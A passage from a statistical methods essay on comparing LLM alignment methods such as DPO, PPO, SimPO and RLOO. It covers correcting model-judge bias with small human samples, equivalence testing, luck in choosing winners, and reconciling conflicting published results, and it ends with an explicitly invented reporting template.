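High agreement on individual pairs doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. If there are no ties and a judge disagrees with people on 10% of pairs, its estimate of a method's win rate can be off by up to 10 points. If all the errors favour method A, a true win rate of 45% becomes 55%. Agreement guarantees the right order only when the disagreement rate is smaller than the true win rate's distance from 50%. For two methods as close as DPO and SimPO in Ahrabian and colleagues' study, where the win rate was 47.5%, the judge would have to agree with people on more than 97.5% of pairs.

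### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Researchers can avoid relying on such a guarantee by measuring the judge's bias and subtracting it. They have the judge compare a large number of pairs and ask people to label a small random sample from the same source, which the judge also labels. The corrected win rate is:

judge's win rate on the large set − (judge's win rate on the sample − human win rate on the sample)

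This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that its estimate is unbiased for any sample size. The method works whether the model's bias comes from length, style or an unknown source. It still estimates what the raters prefer, so if they like long answers, long answers will still raise the corrected win rate.

Suppose the judge prefers A in 58% of 5,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, the judge prefers A 59% of the time and people prefer it 51% of the time. The judge's bias is about 8 points, so the corrected win rate is 50%. Without the correction, A would have appeared to lead by more than 11 standard errors.

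The size of the human sample limits how precise the correction can be. Suppose the judge and the raters disagree on 40 of the 200 pairs, with the judge favouring A in 28 and B in 12. The corrected win rate then has a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 points from the 200 human labels alone. The 5,000 automated verdicts therefore add only as much precision as about 46 extra human labels would.

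The method can be refined by giving the judge's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the sample, so that a poor judge has less influence. In this example the best weight is about 0.59, which lowers the standard error to 2.8 points, the same as about 310 human labels alone would give. The next table shows how the saving in human labels depends on the judge's accuracy. It assumes two nearly equal methods, unlimited automated verdicts and a judge that is equally accurate whichever method is better.

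| Judge's accuracy | Human labels needed, full correction | Human labels needed, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% more | 16% fewer |
| 80% | 20% fewer | 36% fewer |
| 90% | 60% fewer | 64% fewer |
| 95% | 80% fewer | 81% fewer |

A judge as accurate as Spangher and colleagues' would therefore save very little human work. Any judge's savings may also be limited when the models being tested are very capable. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the systems it evaluates can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

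*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested the approach in simulations where the systems were equally good. Ordinary tests on the judge's scores produced false positives, while the corrected tests kept the error rate close to its intended level. The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels, because with very few labels the correction can do worse than the human labels alone. Fifteen labels are still far too few to compare alignment methods, since the standard error would be more than 10 points at the disagreement rate in the example above.

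Researchers have to draw the human sample from the comparison they want to correct. A sample of DPO against PPO is little help in estimating the judge's bias between DPO and KTO, because the responses differ in length and style. Lee and colleagues offer a different estimator that remains unbiased when the share of good responses changes between the human sample and the main test. It requires the judge's accuracy on good responses and on bad ones to stay the same, and a judge that favours long answers will violate that condition when one method produces longer answers than another.

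A team comparing five methods would need a labelled sample for each of the ten pairs, or for each method against a common baseline. It can start with about 100 labels per comparison to estimate how often the judge and the raters disagree, then calculate how many more it needs. Close methods will often need hundreds more, even with an excellent judge. For example, detecting a true 55% win rate would take 1,050 human judgments without a model judge, and around 380 with one that is 90% accurate.

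## What can a study claim about the best method?

"Method A is best" can mean several different things, and each needs different evidence. The table lists five claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A is better than B on one measure in one setting | several training runs of each method, and an interval for the difference that excludes zero |
| A is not worse than B by more than a stated margin | a margin chosen in advance, and an interval that stays within it |
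| A is on the frontier | for each rival, at least one measure on which A beats it |
| A dominates B on all listed measures | a pass on every measure and a clear win on at least one |
| A is best in general | the same result, after careful tuning of every method, across many models, sizes, tasks and datasets |

On a single measure, it is easier to prove that a method is "not worse by more than 2 points" than to prove that it is "better". The "not worse" claim ranks higher here because researchers usually have to prove it on every measure except the one that improved, to show that the gain did not come with too large a loss elsewhere.

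Even the weakest claim covers less than it seems to, because researchers normally score every run on the same test set. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows that extra runs then give a more precise answer for that test set only. To find out whether a method just happens to suit the questions in that set, researchers need a different one. No single study can establish the last claim, because that claim also covers models and tasks the researchers never tried.

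### Why must every measure pass its own test?

Suppose a team wants to show that method A dominates method B on five measures. If A is worse on even one, the claim is false. A high average can't prove the claim, because a large gain in win rate could offset a loss in safety. The team has to test each measure separately, and A has to pass all five tests.

The team doesn't need a Bonferroni correction because A must pass all five tests. If A is truly worse on safety, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the safety test by luck, and it can't be more likely to pass all five tests than to pass that one. A correction would matter if passing any one of the tests were enough.

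Requiring A to pass all five tests lowers power. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, A will pass all five only 33% of the time when it should. Raising that to 80% requires about 96% power on each test, which takes roughly 80% more data.

A can dominate B while equaling it on some measures, but no test can confirm that two methods are exactly equal. A study can instead claim that A isn't worse than B by more than a stated margin on any measure and is better on at least one. The claim that A is better on at least one measure needs a correction for multiple tests, so with five measures the significance threshold for each drops from 5% to 1%.

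### How can a study show that two methods are equally good?

A small enough experiment will find no significant difference between almost any two methods. That result alone therefore doesn't show that the methods perform equally well, though researchers often treat it as evidence that they do.

Equivalence testing starts by assuming that two methods differ meaningfully and requires evidence that they don't. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not affect their decision. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject the hypothesis that A is worse than B by at least the margin, and one to reject the hypothesis that A is better by at least the margin. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the methods are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies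 entirely inside the margin.

For example, one of the 20 versions of DPO in Li's experiment uses a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between two responses once it is large enough. Over five runs each, this version averaged 49.87% on GSM8K (standard deviation 2.43) and plain DPO averaged 49.76% (standard deviation 2.27). The difference is 0.11 points, with a standard error of √(2.43²/5 + 2.27²/5) = 1.49. With so few runs, the 90% interval extends 1.86 standard errors either side, from −2.7 to +2.9 points.

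The equivalence tests give much weaker evidence that the two losses are equally good than the ordinary test's p-value of 0.94 might suggest. The last column below shows how many runs each method would need for an 80% chance of passing if the two were equal.

| Margin | Larger of the two p-values | Equivalent? | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.28 | not shown | about 95 |
| 2 points | 0.12 | not shown | about 24 |
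| 3 points | 0.04 | yes | about 11 |

Even with a margin of 3 points, only the hinge loss would pass out of the 19 alternatives, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice of loss hardly matters. The 3-point result is also weak evidence, because nobody chose that margin before seeing the data.

The run counts come from a formula that Knopov and Shvai give for a true difference of zero, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and M is the margin:

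n = 2σ² · (1.645 + 1.28)² / M²

In their simulations, the formula was reliable with five or more runs per method, so they advise using at least five runs even when the formula gives a lower number.

They developed it after an image-recognition study in which one of them had trained two methods twice each. The scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the study failed to show equivalence within 0.01. With two runs per method, it had about a 3% chance of doing so. An estimated twelve runs per method would have given 80% power, but that estimate rests on so few runs that its approximate 95% interval extends from 4 to 3,542. A pilot of two runs per method is therefore almost useless for planning, and they recommend using a cautious upper estimate of σ instead.

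A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) tested language models on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Four models had significantly different scores in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, so the models still passed the equivalence test.

Researchers have to base the equivalence margin on how large a difference would matter to the decision, not on the data. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs by their prediction loss. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing those results could report either conclusion.

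### How much of a winner's lead is luck?

If 20 equally good methods have independent errors, the top score will still be about 1.9 standard errors above their average. With 100 methods, it will be about 2.5 standard errors above.

If 20 methods all have a true win rate of 60% and each is measured on 200 comparisons, each measured win rate has a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of the 20 will then be about 66% or 67% on average. The effect is smaller when the methods answer the same prompts, because they share some of the sampling error.

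In Li's experiment, each average of five runs has a standard error of about 1 point, so luck alone would put the winner about 2 points above the median. ORPO was 3.7 points above it, which is more than luck would usually produce, but its true lead is probably smaller.

The same thing happens within a method when researchers report the best of many settings or saved checkpoints.

To correct for luck in training and testing, the team should retrain the selected winner with new seeds and test it on prompts that weren't used to select it. The team should retrain the baseline too, because a baseline that scored low by chance makes every other method look better. Only these two methods need extra runs, which limits the added compute. If true differences between methods vary about as much as the errors do, the winner will keep about half of its apparent lead on average. The final report should give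 the new score, not an average of the old and new scores.

### Do the published conclusions contradict each other?

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for simple reward-based methods. They argue that PPO solves a problem that rarely arises with language models. PPO uses clipping to limit the size of each update because large updates can ruin a randomly initialised network, but supervised fine-tuning already gives the policy a good start. In their runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and turning it off slightly improved the reward.

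Their preferred alternative is RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. GPT-4 compared 1,000 responses from each method with the datasets' own reference responses. The table gives the win rates as percentages.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
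|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

In Ahmadian and colleagues' study, RLOO beat PPO easily. Its lead over DPO was large on summaries but only about one standard error on dialogue with Llama. REINFORCE with a baseline scored below DPO in both dialogue tests, so the claim that REINFORCE-style methods beat DPO applies more to RLOO than to that method. The researchers chose each checkpoint by its reward on test prompts and measured win rates on the same prompts, so the win rates are probably a little too high.

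The next table restates this conclusion and four others with their conditions.

| Source | Published conclusion | Conclusion with its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO strictly dominates PPO | When GPT-2 Large wrote positive film reviews, with four settings per method, DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence. |
| Xu and colleagues | PPO surpasses other methods in all cases | With Llama models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, an improved PPO beat a lightly tuned DPO on dialogue reward, safety and programming problems solved. |
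| Ahmadian and colleagues | Simple REINFORCE-style methods beat PPO and DPO | With 7-billion-parameter models, and tuning that Spangher and colleagues call somewhat limited, RLOO had higher GPT-4 win rates than PPO and DPO on summaries and dialogue. |
| Spangher and colleagues | REINFORCE-like methods lead | With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 27 settings per method, GRPO, REINFORCE and online DPO had high win rates on summaries and dialogue. |
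| Li | No loss beats plain DPO | With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, default settings and five seeds, none of 19 alternative losses significantly raised accuracy on GSM8K. |

Some findings that seem to contradict each other are compatible because they compare different methods or measure different tasks. Li's conclusion covers only DPO and other preference losses, so a reward-based method could still do better. In the same paper, an online variant of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at that size. Spangher and colleagues include online DPO in their REINFORCE-like group, so their result does not show that DPO is worse. DPO can also be better at raising a sentiment score with little drift while PPO is better at writing programs.

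The second conclusion in the table is too strong even for its own paper's results. When Xu and colleagues started from the first Llama model, iterative DPO was safer than PPO on both safety measures, though much less helpful. On programming problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO scored slightly below supervised fine-tuning at all three levels of difficulty. PPO beat ordinary DPO on every measure the paper reports for both, but it did not dominate every method.

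The remaining contradiction is about PPO. Two of the studies trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on the same collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, and both used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the preferred responses in the data. If ties count as half a win, PPO won 67.5% of its comparisons in Xu and colleagues' study, and DPO won 65.5%. In Ahmadian and colleagues' study, PPO won 32.0% and DPO won 61.9%. The PPO results differ by more than 35 percentage points, although the DPO results are close.

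A third PPO model, which other developers had trained on the same dialogues, did no better. It had 6 billion parameters, but Rafailov and colleagues found no prompt or temperature at which it beat Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model with no preference training.

The three changes that improved PPO on programming can't explain the gap, because they hardly affected dialogue. Perhaps Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO model learned to give very short answers, which GPT-4 judged worse. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for their RLOO model and 104 for their DPO model. The two studies also used different starting models, reward models and judging prompts. To find the cause, someone would need to run both PPO programs from the same starting model with the same reward model. Until then, a claim about "PPO" could refer to a method that nearly ties with DPO on this task or one that loses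 badly.

### Do results from small models apply to the largest ones?

The largest policy in these five studies had 34 billion parameters, and most had 7 billion or fewer. A company training a much larger model needs to know whether such results hold at that size.

Some findings from small models should hold for larger ones. The derivation of DPO's loss doesn't depend on model size, so a dataset that omits some responses leaves their probabilities unconstrained in a large model too. Small experiments can also reveal bugs, bad data and settings that cause training to collapse, with little compute.

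Rankings are less reliable, as the reversal between the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters showed. Xu and colleagues' programming results suggest that some comparisons carry over better than others. The table shows the percentage of introductory problems that each model solved in five attempts.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.0 | 33.7 | 38.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
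| PPO | 29.4 | 36.4 | 44.4 |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every size, so someone who tested only the smallest model would have ranked those two correctly. But they might also have concluded that PPO was not worth using, because it trailed supervised fine-tuning by 0.6 points at 7B. At 34B, PPO led supervised fine-tuning by 5.8 points.

Small experiments may also be unfair to reward-based methods. Spangher and colleagues found that training with a reward model becomes harder when both the policy and the reward model are small. They list their 2-billion-parameter models as a limitation, because larger reward models may behave differently.

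Companies that train large models could test which alignment method works best on them, but their publications may not include the answer. Cohere's human evaluation showed that Command A's final training stage helped, but not whether a different method would have helped more. *Back to Basics* and *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, by researchers at Cohere and Google, compare methods directly, but on models of about 7 and 2 billion parameters. A company that has tested several methods on its best model has little commercial reason to publish the results for those that did worse.

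Large developers also rarely use only one method. Command A's final stage alternated between two, and Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. A study that starts every method from the same fine-tuned model can't show which one works best on a model already trained with one of the others.

Small studies are useful for deciding what to try on a large model. A team can make them more informative by repeating the comparison at two or three model sizes. If the gap between two methods shrinks or reverses as the models grow, the team should compare them again at the size it plans to release.

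### Do practitioners need a default anyway?

Most developers can't run such comparisons because they have one dataset, a few days of computing time and a deadline. They also can't decide which program to run from a list of conditions. Spangher and colleagues wrote their paper partly to help practitioners choose a method to use out of the box. If researchers recommend nothing, developers still have to choose, and they are left to copy whichever method is most famous.

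A study can recommend a method as a default if it is rarely much worse than the best method, even if it is never the best itself. Suppose method A trails the best method by 0, 1 and 9 points in three settings, and method B trails it by 2 points in all three. B is the safer default for someone who doesn't know which setting resembles their own. Researchers could support such a recommendation by reporting each method's largest shortfall across settings, but few comparisons do.

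A recommendation should also come with the conditions under which it applies. Li advises practitioners to use plain DPO because none of 20 versions improved on it, but also to prefer SimPO, one of those 20, for models of 7 billion parameters or more trained with LoRA. SimPO was the worst of the 20 at 1.5 billion parameters. The two recommendations are compatible only if the first is limited to small models, and the second is based on effectively one run per method.

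A defensible default recommendation specifies when it applies, which settings to start with, how many runs it assumes and what should make a developer abandon it. For example, it might read: "If you have a fixed set of preference pairs and time for four runs, start with DPO at these four settings. If the best run doesn't beat your fine-tuned model on 500 new prompts, check whether the pairs resemble your model's own responses before trying another method." A developer can follow this advice without believing DPO is the best method, and can tell when the advice has failed.

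### A reporting template

The template below contains an invented study by a company that is considering replacing DPO with SimPO.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | whether to replace DPO with SimPO in a customer-service assistant |
| Claim to test, chosen in advance | raters prefer SimPO's responses, and SimPO adds less than 2 points of factual errors and less than 1 point of false refusals |
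| Starting model | one 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 40,000 support conversations |
| Preference data | the same 60,000 pairs for both methods, labelled by the company's own raters |
| Tuning | 12 settings per method; a model judge chose the best on 400 validation prompts; all 24 results are public |
| Final runs | five new seeds per method at the chosen settings |
| Test data | new prompts that neither training nor tuning used |
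| Judges | customers for preference, with names hidden and order randomised; support staff for errors and refusals |
| Compute | 310 processor-hours for DPO and 260 for SimPO, including tuning |

The results come from 2,000 decisive human comparisons, 1,000 factual questions and 1,000 harmless requests. Every run answered all the questions and requests. Differences are SimPO minus DPO, in percentage points.

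| Measure | DPO | SimPO | Result with 90% interval | Requirement | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the other method | 44% | 56% | 56% (53.7% to 58.3%) | above 50% | yes |
| Factual errors | 8.0% | 8.6% | +0.6 (−0.5 to +1.7) | below +2 | yes |
| False refusals | 1.5% | 2.3% | +0.8 (+0.3 to +1.3) | below +1 | not shown |
| Mean length in tokens | 142 | 118 | −24 | none | – |

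| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dominance | neither method dominates the other: SimPO has the higher win rate and DPO has fewer false refusals |
| Supported claim | with this model and data, and 12 settings per method, customers preferred SimPO's responses in 56% of decisive comparisons |
| Unsupported claim | that SimPO meets the limit on false refusals |
| Not tested | other model sizes, other languages, harmful requests, conversations longer than one turn |
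| Decision | keep DPO for now, and test SimPO's refusals on 5,000 new harmless requests with ten new runs per method |
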